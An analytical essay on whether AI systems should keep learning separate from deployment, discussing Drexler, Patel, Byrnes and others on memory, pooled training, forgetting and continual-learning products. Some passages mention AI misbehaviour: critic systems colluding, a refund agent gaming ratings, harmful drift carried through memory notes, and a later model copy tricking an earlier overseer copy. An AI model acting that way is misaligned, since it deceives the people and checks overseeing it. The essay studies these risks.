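In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler expects AI systems to benefit from lasting knowledge of the world and skills that build up over many tasks. He denies that this requires a continuing self, since only the knowledge has to last. In his 2023 review, he called persistent memory "strictly optional". He also suggested that systems that look for flaws in other systems' proposals should have no memory of earlier rounds, to make it harder for them to collude.

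Drexler is right that memory does not turn a model into something like an animal. A hospital's records carry a patient's treatment through dozens of changes of shift without wanting to survive. However, records can also preserve a bad habit. In Menon and colleagues' handovers, the old and new models had separate weights and no common identity, yet the drift passed from one to the other through the record. Similarly, Shah's plan maker and plan executor could carry out a harmful plan without sharing a self. Drexler's reply therefore does not answer most of Shah's objection.

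Memory also matters more for some jobs than for others. A translation service can discard each contract after translating it, but an agent that kept no memory of its last three attempts to fix a program would be useless for long debugging work.

Drexler's claim in his 2019 report that AI systems can separate performance from learning still holds for the weights. Within a task, though, a language model learns from its input in the same computation that produces its answer, so it resembles the human translator more than Drexler suggests. Developers can still separate performance from learning between tasks by clearing the input. They can also choose what an agent keeps, so lasting learning remains optional in his sense.

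The contrast between individual and pooled experience now depends on what developers do with the notes their systems keep. An assistant with a private file on each customer gathers experience one conversation at a time, much as a person does, unless its developer combines the files. Knowledge has also become even easier to transfer than Drexler described, because models with quite different weights can use the same plain-language notes.

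Text in a file also gives people control that they don't have over a brain. A developer can read an agent's notes, correct a mistake or delete them all, whereas no doctor could have found and removed H.M.'s skill at mirror drawing. Deletion is especially effective when the weights are fixed. Deleting SE-Agent's strategies restores the system that refused 99.4% of harmful requests, although the system also loses whatever it learned from them about fixing software.

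Knowing which notes to delete is harder. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that remembers getting good ratings for giving refunds and starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked. Every entry in its memory could be accurate, so checking the entries one by one would turn up nothing to correct.

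## Will developers keep learning separate from deployment?

A bad note is easy to delete because the system's weights never changed. Developers could give up that advantage and let the weights change while the system works, so that it learns more like a person does. Drexler doesn't expect this to become the usual way of building AI agents. His main reason is economic. A company with many copies of a system learns faster if it pools their experience and trains one new version than if each copy learns on its own.

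### A thousand copies for six weeks

Drexler's main example is again the fleet of self-driving cars. When he wrote his report, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, so its pool of driving experience was growing faster and faster. Drexler thinks a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete on performance or safety.

With N copies, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls to 1/N. If a job takes a million hours of experience to learn, one system working day and night would need about 114 years, while a thousand systems would need 1,000 hours each, or about 42 days. The training cost per copy also falls to 1/N, so $10 million of training comes to $10,000 each for a thousand systems. People get neither saving, because each apprentice has to learn the trade separately.

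Drexler applies the same arithmetic to rare mistakes. Suppose an odd arrangement of traffic cones confuses the software in a fleet of N cars. If the developers fix the problem after the first car meets it and before any other car does, a given car's chance of being the one confused is at most 1 in N. Pooling also reduces the need for supervision. People wouldn't tolerate a robot that asked for advice in every new situation, but when a fleet shares what it learns, only one robot has to ask about each situation.

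All this assumes that the copies do similar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example where they don't. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this, since image classification is a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody would find it worthwhile to build a separate training process for each laboratory's slides and for every other small task in a biologist's day.

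Pooling what the assistants learn helps only with what the laboratories' slides have in common. If a thousand laboratories each have an assistant that needs 1,000 hours with that laboratory's own slides, each laboratory still waits the full 42 days.

Collecting experience from many systems at once also can't speed up events. A thousand systems can collect a million hours of experience in 42 days, but that experience won't include how their decisions turned out a year later.

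### Testing and forgetting

Training new versions centrally leaves time to test them before release. Computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in early 2026 that machine learning students are taught that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. A model that keeps learning after release mixes the two, so earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could also easily teach a chatbot to be racist.

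Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that large language models still suffer from it, and that the problem may get worse as the models grow.

A model with two weights shows how training on a new case can make a model worse at an old one. Suppose it predicts a delivery's delay in minutes by adding one weight if it is raining and another if it is rush hour. Both weights are 10, so it correctly predicts 20 minutes for a rainy rush hour. Then it is trained on a new case, rain outside rush hour, where the right answer is 15. The rush-hour weight plays no part in this case, so training doesn't change it and raises the rain weight from 10 to 15. The model now correctly predicts 15 minutes for the new case, but its prediction for a rainy rush hour has risen from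 the correct 20 minutes to 25.

This loss was avoidable, because weights of 15 for rain and 5 for rush hour give the correct answer in both cases, and training on both together would produce them. Developers do this with large models by mixing old data with the new. A company that trains centrally already has the old data, but a copy learning alone on a customer's computer would have to store some of it or find another way to preserve what it learned earlier.

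Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is one such way. Developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to sticking notes into a cookbook, which works well for changing recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a company can keep one for every customer and delete it if it causes trouble. LoRA therefore weakens Patel's macrophage objection, though someone still has to collect the examples and check the result.

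Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about learning during use. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that whatever the agent has learned is only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting. They call this the big world hypothesis. If they are right, a fixed model will always be somewhat wrong about the environment it works in. How much this matters depends on how fast that environment changes compared with how often the developers release a new version.

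### Do agents outcompete tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers away from "tools", which only give advice, and toward "agents", which act on their own.

Part of the argument is that human supervisors slow a system down. If a supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing team's human player had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

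This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for every action, but not against Drexler's separation of learning from deployment. A trading program can act in microseconds using weights that its developers fixed last month.

Branwen's argument about learning is more relevant. A system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, an agent can pick the most informative data, decide how long to think about a problem, or run an experiment to settle a question. Branwen adds that, given enough data to learn when acting wouldn't help, an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decline to act in those cases.

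But the system that chooses the data needn't be the one that does the job. In 2019, Shah pointed out in reply to Branwen that Drexler's model has separate services for improving cognition. One service could search a fleet's recordings for junctions that confuse the software, and another could design the next round of training, while the cars only drive. Together, the services would get better at learning without any car changing itself. Shah still sided with Branwen overall because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services, much as Ngo did.

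The history of large language models supports Drexler's side, since they got most of their knowledge from existing text without having to act. Agency may well matter more as developers run short of existing text and rely on information their systems gather themselves. Even then, developers can train on that information later.

### Learning on the job

Patel made the best-known recent case for learning during use in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for the podcast, Patel still hired people to do the work. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they didn't get better with practice, while the human editors improved by noticing many small things about what the audience liked.

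Patel compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone with a new student after every mistake. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next student notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, nobody will learn to play this way. Patel found a related problem with summaries of earlier work. After summarising its session, a coding agent would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

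Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI and human learning differ only in degree. AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought ordinary extra training, with a bit of reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

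In the same essay, Patel expects AI workers to learn individually and also to merge what they learn across all their copies, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. The December essay adds a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents learn on separate jobs and bring the results back to a "hive mind" model, which then trains on what all of them have learned. The agents would learn individually, as people do, but the company would still pool the results and train centrally, as in Drexler's account.

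The gap between training and deployment could also shrink without disappearing. In a reply to Patel, an AI 2027 co-author described a company that adds another round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. Training and deployment would still be separate steps, but with daily training the developers would have less than a day to test each version, and a harmful habit that takes a week to show up would already have passed through several versions.

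In November 2026, Patel changed position on how soon superintelligence will arrive. In the December essay, Patel had called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build general intelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

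AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently done well. It has many well-defined problems, and researchers can measure whether a new idea works, for example by checking how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI is already doing a good deal of this work. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

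Patel stood by the point about learning on the job eleven days later, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". The change therefore supports Drexler's view that AI can improve very quickly through research and development, without workers that learn on the job. It gives less support to Drexler's view of what that research will produce. Patel expects it to lead to systems that are generally capable in the way people are, and these may well include systems that learn as they work. Developers could then stop separating learning from use because research done separately from use had produced something better.

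### One algorithm or two?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects general AI to learn continually. Suppose a system has learned that people buy less of something when its price rises, and is then given many studies that find no loss of jobs when the minimum wage goes up. It has to form a subtler view that fits both. A language model can do this in training by adjusting its weights, but once deployed it has to reconcile the two ideas with fixed weights. A brain uses the same process whenever it encounters such a conflict. Byrnes sees this as an advantage of brain-like designs, because their developers have to solve the problem of understanding new things only once.

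Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that in-context learning is not a good enough substitute for updating a model's weights. A language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not go beyond what is in the books. It has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, and it has only a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. Each time it produces the next word, it starts again with the same weights. A student with the same books would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read, and pages she couldn't understand at first would start to make sense.

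One critic answered that a model can write explanations for itself as it works. An insight from its last layers then becomes text that its first layers can process at the next step, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes replied that these explanations only give the model more textbook to read. Nobody had tested the idea when they discussed it. The critic also doubted that AI research requires learning things this deeply, since models already know the relevant fields from training and plenty of easier discoveries remain.

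If Byrnes is right, fixed models would have trouble with ideas far from their training data, and developers would have to change the weights to fix this. But they could still do so separately from deployment, by training a new version on the textbooks and testing it before release. To rule this out, Byrnes would need to show that new ideas come up so often, and depend so much on one another, that the work can't wait for the next version.

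Byrnes sees a risk in continual learning. A newly elected president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption can't guarantee that they will still want to years later, and the same is true of an AI that keeps learning. Its developers could keep an early copy and let it veto the later one's decisions, but the later copy might trick the early one, or might have changed for the better. Part of Drexler's economic argument would still hold. Training a brain-like system to competence would cost much more than copying it, so a company could train one and deploy a thousand copies that needed only a little training on the job.

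### What developers are building

Google researchers have built systems that change some of their weights during use. In their Titans design, first published in December 2024, a small memory network runs beside a larger frozen model. When an input is surprising, the memory network adjusts its weights so that the same input would be less surprising next time. It learns from its own stream of input, as a person does. But the larger model stays as the developers tested it, which preserves part of what Drexler wanted.

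Their later model HOPE goes further, with some layers that change quickly to take in new information and others that change slowly to protect what it already knows, a little like the brain's fast and slow learning systems. HOPE beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". They had not tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings, and at most it had 1.3 billion weights, making it much smaller than the leading models of the time. Liu also warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

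Commercial products have mostly separated learning from deployment. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. The training uses one customer's data rather than pooled data, but it still happens before deployment. Social media feeds come closer to continual learning. They adjust to each user in real time, and the results of millions of individual choices flow back to a system that one company owns. This combines the pooling Drexler describes with the constant learning he treats as optional, and it leaves little room to test changes before they reach users.

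Drexler now expects knowledge to move out of the weights and into an explicit store, which developers can update without retraining the model, as he describes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. A system could then take in new facts with less risk of forgetting old ones. This is a less obvious answer to Patel, because the saxophone student in his example already has plenty of facts and needs to learn a skill.

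Some new companies aim to build AI that keeps learning after release. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as people do. Choi, who had warned at Davos about safety tests, has since started a company called Noeri with Carlos Guestrin and raised $110 million. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 482* that they want many small models, "each tuned to a place, a people or a problem", that keep learning after deployment and draw on the private data of separate organisations.

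Noeri is aiming at the kind of work that pooling helps least. A hospital's records or a law firm's files may be too particular to help anyone else, and their owners may not want to share them. Developers have good reasons to keep training general models centrally, and a strong incentive to add local learning wherever the work differs between customers. Testing is harder to split between central and local. If a thousand customers each have a model that keeps learning from their own files, there will soon be a thousand different models, and the developers' pre-release tests won't fully apply to any of them.
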